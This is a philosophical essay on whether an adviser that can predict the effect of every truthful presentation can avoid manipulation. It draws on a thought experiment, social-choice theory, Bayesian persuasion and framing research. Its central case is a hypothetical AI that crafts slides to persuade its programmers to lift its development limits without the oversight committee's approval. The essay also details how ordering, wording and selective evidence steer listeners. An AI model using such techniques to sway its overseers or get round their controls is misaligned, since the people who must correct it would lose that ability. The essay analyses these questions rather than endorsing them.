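# Can an adviser avoid manipulating people when every way it could put the truth decides what they conclude?

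## The adviser who foresees every effect, and the rule against manipulation

Manipulation is a way of influencing people that differs both from forcing them and from giving them good reasons. Philosophers disagree about how to define it, but most thinking about advice includes a rule against it. This non-manipulation norm lets an adviser inform and argue but not manipulate. In medicine, for example, many ethicists hold that a patient's consent is not valid if the doctor manipulated them into giving it. AI researchers have begun to write the norm into training material. The version in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) permits influence through evidence, demonstration and well-reasoned argument, and forbids exploiting psychological weaknesses.

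The rule against manipulation seems to depend on an adviser being able to state the truth and leave the conclusion to the other person. It is doubtful that an adviser can do this if it can predict which conclusion the person will draw from each way of stating the truth.

A thought experiment on the discussion forum LessWrong comes close to this situation. In Douglas Reay's *What should a friendly AI do, in this situation?*, Albert is a young AI whose programmers let it improve its own abilities slowly, under close supervision. Its goal is to be friendly and, as part of that, transparent. Albert finds signs of another AI, Bertram, which a financial company is allowing to improve itself as fast as it can. Albert concludes that Bertram will soon overtake it, that this would be dangerous, and that the programmers should speed up Albert's own development. It prepares a slide presentation that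 is as accurate and transparent as possible, then models how the programmers will react. It predicts that they will still follow their contract, which bars them from speeding Albert up without an oversight committee's approval. So Albert composes another version, which it predicts will persuade them at once.

Reay's persuasive version is easy to condemn because it echoes horror films the programmers have seen and exploits flaws in their understanding of exponential growth. Hardly anyone needed to ask which version was manipulative, so the question in the original is whether an AI may manipulate people for a good end. Some readers thought this was permissible, while others wanted Albert to commit permanently to never doing so.

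In a different case, both versions contain only true statements in plain language, and the programmers fully understand exponential growth. The committee version opens with the contract and the programmers' reasons for signing it, and then describes Bertram. The deadline version opens with the date on which Bertram will probably overtake Albert, and reaches the contract on the last slide. Albert knows that the programmers will refer the matter to the committee if they see the committee version, and will lift the limits that afternoon if they see the deadline version. It also knows what they would decide after seeing any mixture of the two, and that they will carry on as before if it shows them nothing. Which version should Albert show to avoid manipulating them?

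The change also removes an objection from the original thread. One commenter found it "wildly inconsistent" that Albert could be certain the programmers would regret their decision and yet be unable to explain why. In the changed case Albert can explain why, clearly and truthfully, but another clear and truthful explanation leads to a different decision. Other commenters proposed ways to avoid the dilemma, such as an automatic message warning the programmers that Albert was thinking of manipulating them. Reay replied that readers who found a way to avoid it should redefine the situation to restore the core decision. The changed case rules out the warning without further redefinition, because a warning also has to be worded, and Albert can foresee the effect of each wording.

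### Advice on large decisions

Nobody yet has an adviser with Albert's foresight, but people do take advice from AI systems and act on it. *People readily follow personal advice from AI but it does not improve their well-being* (2025) takes its title from the result of a randomised trial with 2,302 UK residents, in which participants talked briefly with OpenAI's GPT-4o about health, careers or relationships. In politics, Rey (2026), in *From Shadow to Institutional AI*, cites preliminary figures from the Inter-Parliamentary Union showing that 88% of parliaments report using AI, though this includes any use at all and is little evidence of advice on how to vote. In October 2026 a journalist asked the AI ethicist Joanna Bryson how anyone could tell whether a president with an AI assistant was still in control or was just endorsing the machine's conclusion. Bryson (2026) answered, in *Can a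 president consult an AI oracle?*, that there is no simple way to monitor for good use, and that what matters is that powerful people sit in a network that holds them to account. That is sensible, but it doesn't settle what the assistant should tell the president.

MacAskill and Davidson (2026), in *The importance of AI character*, expect AI systems to advise political leaders and chief executives and to draft legislation. They also give a more ordinary example, in which someone asks an AI whom to vote for, has only weak views on the question and on how to think it through, and would be happy with many kinds of answer. Presentation can influence such a person most, because they have few firm views to weigh it against. MacAskill and Davidson also consider the objection that human goals and market forces will outweigh any influence from an AI's character. They accept much of this, but think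 that loosely held goals leave room for influence and that modest effects could add up over hundreds of millions of conversations.

*Desired behaviour for AI advising humans on important decisions* (2026), an exploratory note from the research organisation Forethought, considers how an AI should answer four invented requests for advice. Its author spent a couple of days on it and calls the conclusions very tentative. The head of a leading AI company asks whether to pause development after ambiguous warnings from the safety team; a legislative aide has to pick two or three health bills out of about a dozen; an OpenAI executive is dividing computing power among teams; a product manager wants a change of career. The author wrote the answer they hoped an AI would give to each request and compared it with the answers from ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. The models mostly went straight into detailed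 analysis. They rarely asked the company head whether one person should be making this decision alone, or pointed out biases that might be at work.

The author's own answer to the company head does both. It is a good answer, but it also shows how much an adviser can settle without saying anything false. The author grants that both sides of the dilemma are real, but lists only biases that favour carrying on: a flattering view of the company's own safety culture, the momentum of long work, and the dislike of losing to competitors. An equally truthful answer could have added that executives fear blame for accidents, and that a safety team's job is to look for alarming things. The company head would quite possibly decide the same way after either answer, and an adviser like Albert would know in advance whether that was so.

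The same difficulty arises in the draft rules that Forethought's note offers for AI developers to adopt. Under these rules, the AI should not "push users toward any particular view or decision". It should also anticipate whether the user will find a point preachy or a change of frame frustrating, and hold back if so. These requirements are compatible, because predicting that someone will be annoyed is different from predicting what they will decide. But both predictions rely on the same model of the listener, so a system that becomes very good at one will probably become good at the other.

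### Decisive advisers and two kinds of neutrality

An adviser is a person or AI system that gives information or argument to a listener, the person or group who must reach a conclusion. The presentation is everything the adviser chooses when telling the truth: wording, order, emphasis, and which facts and examples to include. An adviser is decisive when its choice among truthful presentations predictably determines which conclusion the listener reaches.

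More formally, let P be the set of truthful presentations open to the adviser, and for each p in P let c(p) be the conclusion the listener would draw from it. The adviser is decisive if c takes at least two different values on P and the adviser knows c. If c is constant, the listener draws the same conclusion however the adviser arranges the facts, so foresight gives the adviser no extra power. If c varies but the adviser cannot predict it, the adviser still influences the listener, but without knowing what the effect will be. Most human advisers can partly predict c, because they have a rough sense of how different wordings change the odds of each conclusion.

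Whether a decisive adviser can be neutral depends on the kind of neutrality. A presentation is neutral in effect if it does not lead people toward any particular conclusion. It is neutral in aim if the adviser chose it without regard to where it would lead them. Albert's original slides were roughly neutral in aim. Albert hoped for a particular decision, but it arranged the slides for accuracy, before it had modelled anyone's reaction. The slides were not neutral in effect, because showing them would have sent the matter to the committee.

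The distinction is old in political philosophy. According to *Embracing Contradiction* (2025), John Rawls separated neutrality of aim from neutrality of effect, which he thought impossible because institutions such as schools influence the social climate whatever anyone intends. Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025), in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*, make a similar case about chatbots. Suppose a user asks what share of the budget should go to schools, and the model avoids the question by giving the current share, 30%. The figure is accurate, but the user may still take it as an endorsement. Fisher and colleagues add that neither kind of neutrality is easy to check, since the consequences of an action are uncertain and nobody can fully know another's intent.

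A decisive adviser faces only half of this difficulty, because it knows the consequences of what it says. It knows that each way it could present the truth will lead the person to one conclusion rather than another, and therefore that it cannot be neutral in effect. It is much less clear whether an adviser with this knowledge can still be neutral in aim.

### What counts as manipulation

None of this yet shows that Albert would be manipulating anyone, because that depends on what manipulation is. *The Ethics of Manipulation* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2018, revised March 2026) sorts most accounts of manipulation into three rough families.

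On one view, manipulation bypasses the target's reason. The textbook example is the popular idea of subliminal advertising, in which a flashed message to drink Coke influences viewers without their weighing any reasons. (Real subliminal advertising is almost certainly far less effective.) An influential version of this view, by Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum, equates manipulation with hidden influence, which people are not aware of and could not easily become aware of. But nagging and guilt trips are manipulative, and almost everyone notices them. Philosophers can broaden the definition to include any non-rational influence, but then dressing up for a job interview counts as manipulation too.

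Trickery accounts extend the idea of deception to cover other ways of getting someone to adopt a faulty state of mind, such as an unwarranted emotion or attention to the wrong thing. Shakespeare's Iago, who works Othello up into baseless suspicion, is a clear example. These accounts don't cover a friend who threatens to sulk until he gets his way, since he need not trick anybody.

The idea that manipulation is pressure short of coercion fits the sulking friend better. Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King describe a doctor who makes clear that he or she will be upset if the patient refuses a drug. The patient is not convinced, but is intimidated enough to take it. The pressure account does not cover pure misdirection, which involves no pressure, and most of the philosophers who write about manipulative pressure claim only that it is one form of manipulation.

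Other proposals include accounts of manipulation as influence that fails to track reasons, and Michael Klenk's view that a manipulator is careless about whether the influence reveals reasons to the target. But the three families are enough to show how awkward the changed Albert case is.

Neither version of the slides pressures the programmers, so if manipulation were only pressure, both would be fine. If manipulation is hidden influence, both look manipulative, because the programmers can see the slides but cannot see that their order decided the matter. Robert Noggle's 1996 account of manipulation as trickery is harder to apply. The programmers end up with true beliefs either way, and if we assume that their level of alarm is also reasonable either way, any trickery must lie in what they attend to. On Noggle's account, attention goes wrong when someone attends too much to something less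 relevant to the choice. The deadline version might draw too much attention to the date, or the committee version too much to the contract. Someone who knew how much attention each deserved could tell which version was the trick, but it is not obvious that there is a right amount.

### Three things "incoherent" could mean

Depending on the account, both versions are manipulative, neither is, or it is hard to see what would settle the question. People who say the rule against manipulation becomes incoherent for an adviser whose wording decides what others conclude may mean any of these, and they are quite different complaints.

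There may be no way to present the truth that complies with the norm. VAuroch, a commenter on the Albert post, argued that someone who can reliably predict another person's actions "cannot help but manipulate" them, because merely giving them information influences them in a known way. Staying silent doesn't avoid the problem, since it also has a foreseeable result. If this is right, the norm gives a decisive adviser no guidance, and the natural response is to replace it with a weaker one.

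The norm might instead be empty, meaning that every truthful presentation complies. One argument for this view, the inevitability argument, is that every presentation influences people, so choosing one for its influence is not wrong in itself. Under an empty norm, an adviser can pick the conclusion it likes and present the true statements that lead there without breaking the norm. In practice this seems the more worrying possibility, because nobody would notice anything wrong. The rule in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* comes close to being empty. Both of Albert's versions consist of evidence and argument and exploit no obvious weakness, so both seem to pass. But the neighbouring rule, on epistemic autonomy, forbids "undisclosed nudging toward conclusions", and on a natural reading both versions break it.

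Or the norm might be indeterminate, with no fact about which presentations comply. Steven Byrnes gives an argument for this in *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)*. Byrnes thinks people ordinarily judge whether someone was manipulated by tracing that person's action back to its ultimate source. They conclude that the person was manipulated if the source is someone else's free will rather than the person's own. This treats free will as having no causes. But the better an observer can model a person, the more of those causes the observer can see, including the causes of the person's deepest desires, and so the idea that the observer is or isn't manipulating them becomes "less coherent". Byrnes expects that in practice the norm would resemble an empty one, because humans who learn to steer others generally describe what they do as counsel or inspiration,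 and an AI could do the same.

A commenter objected that deception, at least, can be defined without such a picture of free will. On this definition, one party deceives another by communicating falsehoods or partial truths that predictably give the other incorrect beliefs, which the other then acts on in a way that serves the first party's preferences. That seems right, and it counts Iago as a deceiver. But it doesn't help when an adviser must choose between two sets of slides that would both leave the programmers with correct beliefs.

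Indeterminacy is easy to confuse with ordinary vagueness. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two philosophers who deny that manipulation has a strict definition. Felicia Ackerman holds that no single feature is necessary or sufficient for it. Shlomo Cohen places influences on a continuum with no clear boundary, according to how far they have features such as being non-transparent or exploiting psychological vulnerabilities. But Cohen's continuum has clear cases at both ends, and a norm against manipulation can rule out a great deal even if its boundary is vague. To show that the norm fails for a decisive adviser, a critic would have to establish that the adviser's choices typically fall in the unclear middle. Albert's two versions may well fall there, since their influence is non-transparent but exploits no particular vulnerability, though the horror-film version falls outside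 it.

A decisive adviser cannot be neutral in effect. That alone would make the norm unsatisfiable only if avoiding manipulation required neutrality in effect, and none of the three families says that it does. A doctor who shows a patient a clear scan of a broken wrist knows what the patient will conclude, but few people would call that manipulation.

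## How wording, order and choice of examples can fix a conclusion

Almost any honest account of the scan will lead the doctor's patient to the same belief, but Albert can get either decision by choosing which honest account to give.

In the model, c(p) is the conclusion that the listener draws from a truthful presentation p. If each p leads to one definite conclusion, none is neutral in effect. This includes a more balanced presentation, since it also has its own c(p). Leaving the listener undecided isn't neutral either, because indecision has consequences too and only some presentations lead to it.

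Real listeners are less predictable than this. If chance affects what they conclude, c(p) becomes a set of probabilities, such as 70% for the committee and 30% for lifting the limits. Some presentation might make every conclusion equally likely, but that is hardly neutral when the facts strongly favour one, because it makes the others far more likely than most honest accounts would.

All this is as true of the doctor as of Albert, so a lack of neutrality in effect can't be what makes Albert's position troubling. It is troubling because Albert's c varies, and we need to explain how c can vary when every presentation is true.

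### Order

Suppose a woman is deciding how to care for her elderly father, who can no longer live alone, and she can't afford a carer. Taken separately, three claims seem right to her: she should keep her full-time job, her father should live with her, and he should have company during the day. She can satisfy any two of these, but not all three.

Suppose any two of three claims can be true together, but all three can't. An adviser limited to the truth can't assert all three, but it can still influence which ones a person accepts. It can ask her about them one at a time, or remind her of things she has said before, and every question will be honest. If she accepts each claim that fits what she has already accepted and rejects any that doesn't, she will accept whichever two come up first and reject the last.

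| Claim the adviser raises last | What she has already accepted | What she decides |
|---|---|---|
| He should have company during the day | She keeps her job and he lives with her | He spends the working day alone |
| He should live with her | She keeps her job and he has company | He moves to a care home |
| She should keep her job | He lives with her and has company | She gives up work |

Swapping the first two claims doesn't change the outcome, so the six possible orders give three outcomes. More generally, if n claims are jointly inconsistent but any n − 1 of them are consistent, n! orders give n outcomes. The woman would probably not feel that anyone had pushed her, because at each step she accepted what seemed right and refused to contradict herself.

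List (2004), in *A Model of Path-Dependence in Decisions over Multiple Propositions*, worked out when this can happen. In his model, a person has an initial disposition on each proposition, which is the verdict they would give if they considered it alone. They then consider the propositions in some order. If the propositions they have already accepted imply an answer on the next one, they adopt that answer, even against their disposition. Otherwise, they follow their disposition.

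List gives the example of compulsory national service. Someone is inclined to agree that young people should be free to plan their lives after school, and that if so, national service is unjustifiable. They are also inclined to agree that national service reduces youth crime, and that if so, it is justifiable. If they consider freedom first, they conclude that national service is unjustifiable, and later reject the idea that reducing crime would justify it. If they consider crime first, they conclude that it is justifiable, and end up denying that young people should be free to plan their lives. They start with the same dispositions in both cases, and every inference is valid.

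List proved that two orders can lead a person to opposite verdicts on a proposition exactly when their initial dispositions are inconsistent with respect to it, meaning that some of the things they are inclined to accept imply the proposition and others imply its negation. If everything they are inclined to accept could be true together, no two orders can lead them to opposite verdicts. Order can still have a weaker effect if they haven't worked out what their views imply. They may have no opinion on a question asked early, but say yes if it comes after the premises that imply that answer. So an adviser can sometimes decide, by choosing the order, whether even a consistent listener reaches a verdict.

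The rule of keeping earlier commitments over later claims is most natural where commitments are hard to reverse, as with legal precedent or a government's public promises. The woman with the elderly father can reverse hers. She might keep the newest claim and drop an earlier one, but order would still matter, since she would always keep the last claim. To stop the adviser's ordering from affecting her conclusion, she would have to consider all three claims together and have a settled view about which matters least.

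Groups are more vulnerable than individuals to the order in which questions are put. List adapts an example from the philosopher Philip Pettit in which three government ministers hold separate votes on raising spending for education, for health and for defence, and on raising taxes. Each minister wants a different pair of the three spending increases. None wants higher taxes, and all agree that taxes would have to rise only if all three increases were approved. Each minister's views are consistent. If the vote on taxes comes first, the government rules out a tax rise, approves two spending increases, and has to refuse the third. If it comes last, the government approves all three increases by two votes to one and is then committed to a tax rise that every minister opposes.

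Replacing majority voting doesn't solve this. List showed that if a group decides each proposition by combining its members' views on it, counts everyone equally and always reaches a decision, then for some combinations of rational views the result will depend on the order in which the propositions are considered. Under majority voting, the order doesn't matter if the members can be lined up from left to right so that, on every proposition, those in favour are all on one side of those against. List also noted that whoever sets the order can get the result they prefer, given enough information and computing power. Most people who set agendas have little of either, but Albert, which advises a group of programmers, has plenty of both.

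### Wording

Wording can work in the same way as order. In *Framing as Path Dependence*, Gold and List (2004) apply the model to a problem by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, in which a disease will kill 600 people unless the authorities act. Some people read that one programme would certainly save 200 lives, and that the other had a one-third chance of saving everybody and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. Others read about the same programmes in terms of deaths. They were told that 400 people would certainly die under the safe programme, and that there was a one-third chance that nobody would die under the risky one. Most people preferred the safe programme when they read about lives saved and the risky one when they read about deaths.

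Gold and List suppose that a person is inclined to accept two principles. The first is that it isn't worth risking that nobody is saved when some people can be saved for certain. The second is that it is unacceptable to consign some people to certain death when there is a chance that nobody will die. Given the facts of the case, the first principle implies choosing the safe programme and the second implies choosing the risky one. Describing the outcomes as lives saved brings the first principle to mind, while describing them as deaths brings the second to mind. The person stops once they have an answer, so they never consider the principle that would have given the opposite one.

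On this account, a framing effect requires that the listener's dispositions be inconsistent in the way List described, and that the two wordings lead the listener to consider them in different orders. Logic can establish the inconsistency, but only experiments can establish that the wordings change the order, and Gold and List say that this needs more research. Their explanation fits the changed Albert case fairly well. The programmers presumably believe both that they should keep to their contract and that they should not let a dangerous AI overtake them. The committee version of the slides brings up the contract first, and the deadline version brings up the danger first.

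### Choice of examples

The adviser can also choose which truths to include. Suppose ten true cases bear on a question, six supporting conclusion A and four supporting B. The listener has time for only three, and adopts whichever conclusion most of those three support.

Suppose six of ten cases support A and four support B, and an adviser shows three to a listener who sides with the majority. Of the 120 possible selections, 80 lead to A (20 contain three cases for A and 60 contain two) and 40 lead to B. An adviser that knows how the listener decides can therefore secure either conclusion, though a listener who read all ten cases would choose A. Drawing three cases at random would lead to A two times in three.

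A selection that leads to B may not look one-sided. Of the 40 selections that do so, 36 include a case for A, so the listener would see two cases for B and one for A and might well think the adviser had been fair. Stronger overall evidence for A would not help much, because even with 98 cases for A and only two for B, the adviser could still show both cases for B and one for A.

Reading more cases helps, but the listener has to read most of them. Six of the original ten cases support A and four support B, so an adviser who shows seven can still produce a majority for B by including all four cases for B and only three for A. If the listener reads eight, the adviser can produce a tie but not a majority for B.

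However, this listener makes the obvious mistake of treating the three cases as if nobody had chosen them. A more careful listener would ask why the adviser had shown her these cases and not others, which would make her much harder to steer.

### A listener who knows the adviser's policy

Economists usually study the opposite extreme, a listener who reasons perfectly. She is a Bayesian, which means she assigns probabilities to what might be true and revises them by Bayes' rule when she learns something. She also knows the adviser's policy, which is what the adviser would show her in each situation.

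In *Bayesian Persuasion*, Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011) describe a prosecutor who wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty. Before hearing any evidence, the judge thinks the probability of guilt is 0.3. She wants to reach the right verdict and considers convicting an innocent person as bad as acquitting a guilty one, so she convicts if the probability reaches 0.5. The prosecutor decides which tests to run and which witnesses to question, but must report the full results honestly. The judge knows what he chose to investigate and why.

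Of every 100 defendants, 30 are guilty. If the investigation is uninformative, the judge acquits everyone. If it reveals everything, she convicts only the 30 who are guilty. The prosecutor's best plan is an investigation that points to guilt for all 30 guilty defendants and for 30 of the 70 innocent ones. When the judge sees this result, she correctly puts the probability of guilt at exactly 0.5, and she convicts because Kamenica and Gentzkow assume that she decides ties in the prosecutor's favour. She therefore convicts 60 defendants out of 100, although she knows that only 30 are guilty.

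The prosecutor can't win convictions in more than 60% of cases. The judge starts with a 0.3 probability of guilt, and her probability after hearing the result must still average 0.3, because a Bayesian can't expect evidence to move her in a particular direction. She convicts only when her probability is at least 0.5. If she convicts in a share q of cases, then 0.5 × q can be at most 0.3, so q can be at most 0.6. Kamenica and Gentzkow also show that no other form of communication would give the prosecutor more than he gains in this model.

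This is why the adviser can't lead such a listener to either conclusion at will. The prosecutor can guarantee an acquittal by showing the judge nothing useful, but he can't guarantee a conviction. If he had a truthful presentation that got a conviction every time, the judge would know that he would use it for guilty and innocent defendants alike, so she would learn nothing about guilt from it. She would still put the probability of guilt at 0.3 and acquit.

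The same reasoning protects a careful listener in the example with ten cases. If she knows that the adviser always argues for B when it can, she learns little more from seeing two cases for B and one for A than that at least two cases for B exist. She will therefore treat what she sees as weak evidence.

Order and wording affect an ideal Bayesian even less. Albert's two versions contain the same facts, so differences such as the position of the contract in the slides would not in themselves change her conclusion. But she might infer from Albert's choice of version which decision he wanted, and that could be worth knowing, since he is well informed.

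Even so, the judge can end up much worse informed than she might have been. With no investigation, she acquits everyone and is right in 70 cases out of 100. Under the prosecutor's plan, she correctly acquits 40 people and correctly convicts 30, so she is again right in 70 cases, but the prosecutor gets twice as many convictions as the facts justify. An honest and complete investigation would have made her right every time.

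### Evidence the adviser leaves out

Kamenica and Gentzkow's prosecutor can't hide what he finds, but many advisers can. Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?* (2007) describes a clever arguer whose job is to sell a box that may or may not contain a diamond. By law he can say only true things, but he doesn't have to say everything he knows. The arguer points out that the box has a blue stamp, and that boxes with diamonds are more likely to have one. Does the buyer have to become more confident each time the arguer mentions another sign of a diamond?

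A seller who leaves things out doesn't mislead a buyer who pays attention to what is missing. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, considers a seller with a closed box that holds up to 100 apples. The seller can't lie about the number, but he can be vague. If he says nothing, buyers can conclude that the box is empty, because a seller with three apples would have said "at least three". If he says "at least six", there must be exactly six, because with seven he would have said "at least seven" and got a better price. Buyers always assume the lowest number compatible with what the seller tells them, so he may as well tell them the exact number.

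*Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) proves a similar result for a salesman who can report or conceal any of his data about a product. The salesman can always disclose everything, so he will conceal data only if the buyer's estimate of quality ends up at least as high as it would under full disclosure. But the proof, like the limit on the prosecutor, relies on rational estimates being correct on average. If concealment made some products look better than they are, others would look worse than they are, and salesmen with those products would disclose everything instead. The salesman therefore gains nothing by concealing data.

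Milgrom also considered a buyer who can take in only some of the data, like the listener who has time for three cases. In one equilibrium, the salesman reports the most favourable items he has, and the buyer assumes that everything he left out is no better than the least favourable item he reported. He doesn't fool her, but she doesn't learn everything. Suppose the listener knows that the adviser with ten cases wants her to accept B, and it shows her three cases for B. She can tell that at least three of the ten support B, but not how many more do. If only two did, the third case she saw would not have supported B.

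So suspicion works well when the listener knows a lot about the adviser and its evidence. She must know which conclusion the adviser wants, or she can't tell what the worst interpretation is. A customer knows that a salesman wants to sell, but a person who asks an AI system about a career change may not know which way it leans, if it leans at all. The listener must also be able to tell when evidence is missing. Milgrom points out that his main result in effect assumes that the buyer can check the statement "I have reported everything I know." If investors can't check this, a company manager with bad news can stay silent, and they may take him for one of the many managers who have no news. An adviser that knows vastly more than its listener can often hide evidence in the same way, because she won't notice the absence of evidence she has never heard of.

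### Limited reasoning and unsettled values

An adviser who says only true things can steer even a Bayesian whose reasoning is limited. Abram Demski's *All Mathematicians are Trollable* (2018) proves this for a mathematician who assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and updates them as someone shows her theorems. The proof assumes that her probabilities are computable, so she can't know every theorem in advance, and that she gives no theorem a probability of zero.

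Suppose a mathematician thinks a statement x is as likely to be true as false. An adviser that wants to lower her confidence looks for a theorem t that she hasn't seen and would consider at most 50% likely if x were true. It then proves to her that x implies t. This is correct, because t is a theorem and so every statement implies it, but she doesn't know that t is a theorem. She rules out the possibility that x is true and t is false, which accounted for at least half of the probability she gave to x. She rules out none of the possibilities in which x is false, so her odds on x fall by at least half.

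The adviser can repeat this with another theorem. After ten rounds, the odds have fallen from even to less than one in a thousand. A suitable theorem always exists, because otherwise a computer program could use the mathematician's probabilities to separate every provable statement from every refutable one, which no program can do. A similar trick raises the odds, and if x is a statement that nobody can prove or refute, the adviser can move her odds up and down as often as it likes.

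The mathematician could try the defence that protected the judge and consider why the adviser chose these theorems. Demski reports that someone suggested this, comparing it to watching a person pull balls out of a pit, where the colours are different evidence if the person is picking them on purpose. A follow-up post, *You Can't Beat a Troll by Predicting It*, argues that steering the mathematician is fairly easy and that predicting the adviser's strategy doesn't prevent it. But *An Untrollable Mathematician*, a later post in the same series, describes a way of updating under which her beliefs eventually settle, whatever order the truths arrive in. Before then, an adviser can still cause large swings in her beliefs about most statements, but the result does show that how easily truths can mislead limited reasoners depends partly on how they update.

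Someone with no such limits could still be open to influence if her values were unsettled. The judge in Kamenica and Gentzkow's example has fixed values. She considers convicting an innocent person as bad as freeing a guilty one, so her threshold for conviction is a 0.5 probability of guilt. If she thought convicting an innocent person was twice as bad, the threshold would be two-thirds. Now imagine a judge who hasn't decided between these two views and correctly believes that the probability of guilt is 0.6. She might acquit after reading a true account of someone who spent twenty years in prison for another person's crime, or convict after reading a true account of what a freed murderer did next. Neither account changes the probability of guilt, so the rule that limits how far evidence can move her beliefs doesn't protect her.

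The woman with the elderly father may be in the same position. She might know all the relevant facts and understand that she can't have everything she wants, but still have no settled view about whether her job matters more than time with him. List would count her initial dispositions as a failure of perfect rationality because they are inconsistent. That seems to describe the model correctly, but it would be odd to tell her that she had made a mistake. She hasn't yet decided what matters most to her, and the adviser's questions are part of how she decides.

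An adviser can therefore decide what a listener concludes only if the listener's reasoning is limited or her values are unsettled. A group can have these weaknesses even if none of its members does, as the example of the three ministers shows. If a listener reasons perfectly, knows how the adviser chooses what to say and has settled values, order and wording don't change her conclusion, and selective evidence can change it only within limits.

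### Decisive everywhere, or only where the reasons are balanced

Those limits become loose when a decision is close. If the judge convicts at a threshold of 0.5, the prosecutor can get convictions at a rate of at most twice her starting probability of guilt. If she starts at 0.05, he can get a conviction at most 10% of the time. If she starts at 0.49, he can get one up to 98% of the time, and he can always get an acquittal by showing her nothing, so he has almost complete control over the verdict.

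An adviser could therefore be decisive in two senses. An adviser that is decisive everywhere can use true statements to lead the listener to either conclusion on any question, however strong the reasons on one side. An adviser that is decisive only where reasons are balanced can do this only on close questions. On other questions, every truthful presentation leads the listener to the conclusion that the reasons support. In the model, c varies on every question for the first adviser and only on close questions for the second.

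The listener who reads three cases and counts them is close to the worst situation. An adviser can lead her to B even when only two cases support it and 98 oppose it, so her conclusion depends almost entirely on the adviser rather than the evidence. The judge is in a far better position. The prosecutor's choice of tests can influence her most when she is unsure of the verdict, and it is unlikely to change her verdict when the defendant is obviously innocent.

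Influence over close questions can still do harm. Many of the most important decisions are close, and a wrongful conviction harms an innocent defendant even if the judge was nearly indifferent. The woman might think that giving up work and moving her father to a care home were about equally good, but she and her father would live very differently depending on which she chose. An adviser that always tips close decisions in the same direction could also change a great deal over thousands of cases without ever persuading anyone of something unreasonable.

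The changed Albert case doesn't settle which sort of adviser Albert is. The programmers face a real conflict between a promise they made for good reasons and a danger they didn't foresee, so it isn't surprising that the order of the slides could change their decision. It would be much more alarming if Albert could also have found a truthful presentation that got the limits lifted even when Bertram was ten years behind.

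## How far people can be steered by true statements

Albert's ability to bring about either decision is an assumption of the thought experiment. Whether a real adviser could do the same depends on how much people's conclusions change with the presentation, and on how well the adviser can predict the change. Psychologists have decades of evidence on the first question, but the evidence on the second is recent and limited.

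### Lives saved and lives lost

McNeil, Pauker, Sox and colleagues (1982), in *On the elicitation of preferences for alternative therapies*, asked 238 patients with chronic conditions, 491 graduate students and 424 physicians to imagine that they had lung cancer and to choose between surgery and radiation. At the time, surgery offered better survival in the long term and radiation in the short term. Some people read the chances of living, and others read the same information as the chances of dying. In all three groups, surgery was substantially more attractive to those who read the chances of living. *Puzzle: Surgery or Radiation*, a teaching exercise on what seems to be the same problem, reports that 84% of doctors chose surgery after reading that 90% of patients survive the first month, and 50% did after reading that 10% die in it. The exercise doesn't name the study behind these figures,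 so they are only a rough guide.

Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015), in *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection*, report better figures for the disease problem that Gold and List analysed, in which people choose between a safe programme and a risky one. They gave versions of it to 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. Among the philosophers, 79% chose the risky programme when the options were described in terms of deaths, and 32% when they were described in terms of lives saved. Among the others, the figures were 83% and 43%. Most of the philosophers said they already knew about framing effects, but this knowledge made no detectable difference.

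The two wordings may not mean quite the same thing. The psychologist David Mandel suggested that people read "200 people will be saved" as "at least 200", and "400 people will die" as "at least 400", in which case switching programmes could be rational. Schwitzgebel and Cushman doubted this, partly because experts presumably know that the numbers are meant to be exact. The replication reported in *Risky-choice framing effects persist when option descriptions are matched and complete* (DeKay, 2026) found what the title states, which also counts against the idea that gaps in the descriptions explain the whole effect.

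Framing does not always matter this much. *High But Not Low Probability of Gain Elicits a Positive Feeling Leading to the Framing Effect* reports a small experiment in which 79% of people gambled under the loss wording and 29% under the gain wording when the chance of winning was high. When the chance was low, the figures were 42% and 46%, which is no framing effect. In *Replication Rate, Framing, and Format Affect Attitudes and Decisions about Science Claims*, people chose between two drugs after reading how often scientific results replicate. With a replication rate of 92%, 7% chose one of the drugs when the wording was positive and 58% when it was negative. With a rate of 8%, the figures were 38% and 46%, a difference small enough to be chance.

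The framing effect shrinks when people have more time to choose or see both wordings. In *Time to Pay Attention?*, 45 people gambled 30 percentage points more often under the loss wording when they had one second to choose, but only 12 points more often when they had as long as they liked. *A systematic review of risky-choice framing effects* describes an experiment by James Druckman in which the effect disappeared when the safe option read "200 people will be saved and 400 people will die". Druckman's result may be compatible with DeKay's, since a description can be complete and still count only lives saved. Schwitzgebel and Cushman's respondents also moved closer to an even split on a second problem after answering a similar one with the opposite wording.

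Telling people to think harder did not reduce the framing effect. Schwitzgebel and Cushman asked half their respondents to consider arguments for and against their first reaction and to imagine other ways of describing the case, and made them wait 15 seconds before answering. These people spent nearly twice as long on the problem and showed just as large a framing effect. So an adviser seems to protect people by giving them the other wording, rather than by telling them in general to be careful.

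### The order of moral questions

In *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?* (2012), the same two researchers reported that professional philosophers and two comparison groups all showed order effects of similar size on well-known moral dilemmas. Their 2015 experiment repeated the test with the trolley problem, in which a runaway boxcar is about to kill five people. In the Switch case, someone diverts it onto a sidetrack, where it kills one person. In the Push case, someone stops it by pushing a hiker into its path. Respondents rated each action from 1 (extremely good) to 7 (extremely bad), with 4 as neutral.

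The average rating for Switch was 3.2 (mildly good) when it came first and 4.2 (just on the bad side of neutral) when it came second. The rating for Push moved much less, from 5.5 to 5.2. People who had just condemned pushing the hiker tended to bring their view of the switch into line with it, while people who started with the switch mostly still condemned the push. As a result, 24% of respondents rated the two actions equally when Switch came first, and 45% did when it came second.

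Philosophers did no better than anyone else here, and neither did those who claimed expertise on these problems or said they'd had a stable opinion beforehand. Among ethics professors, the share who rated the cases equally rose from 26% to 56%, but there were only 99 of them, so their apparent extra susceptibility could be due to chance. *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, a guest post on the philosophy site Daily Nous, reports that later work has confirmed the finding.

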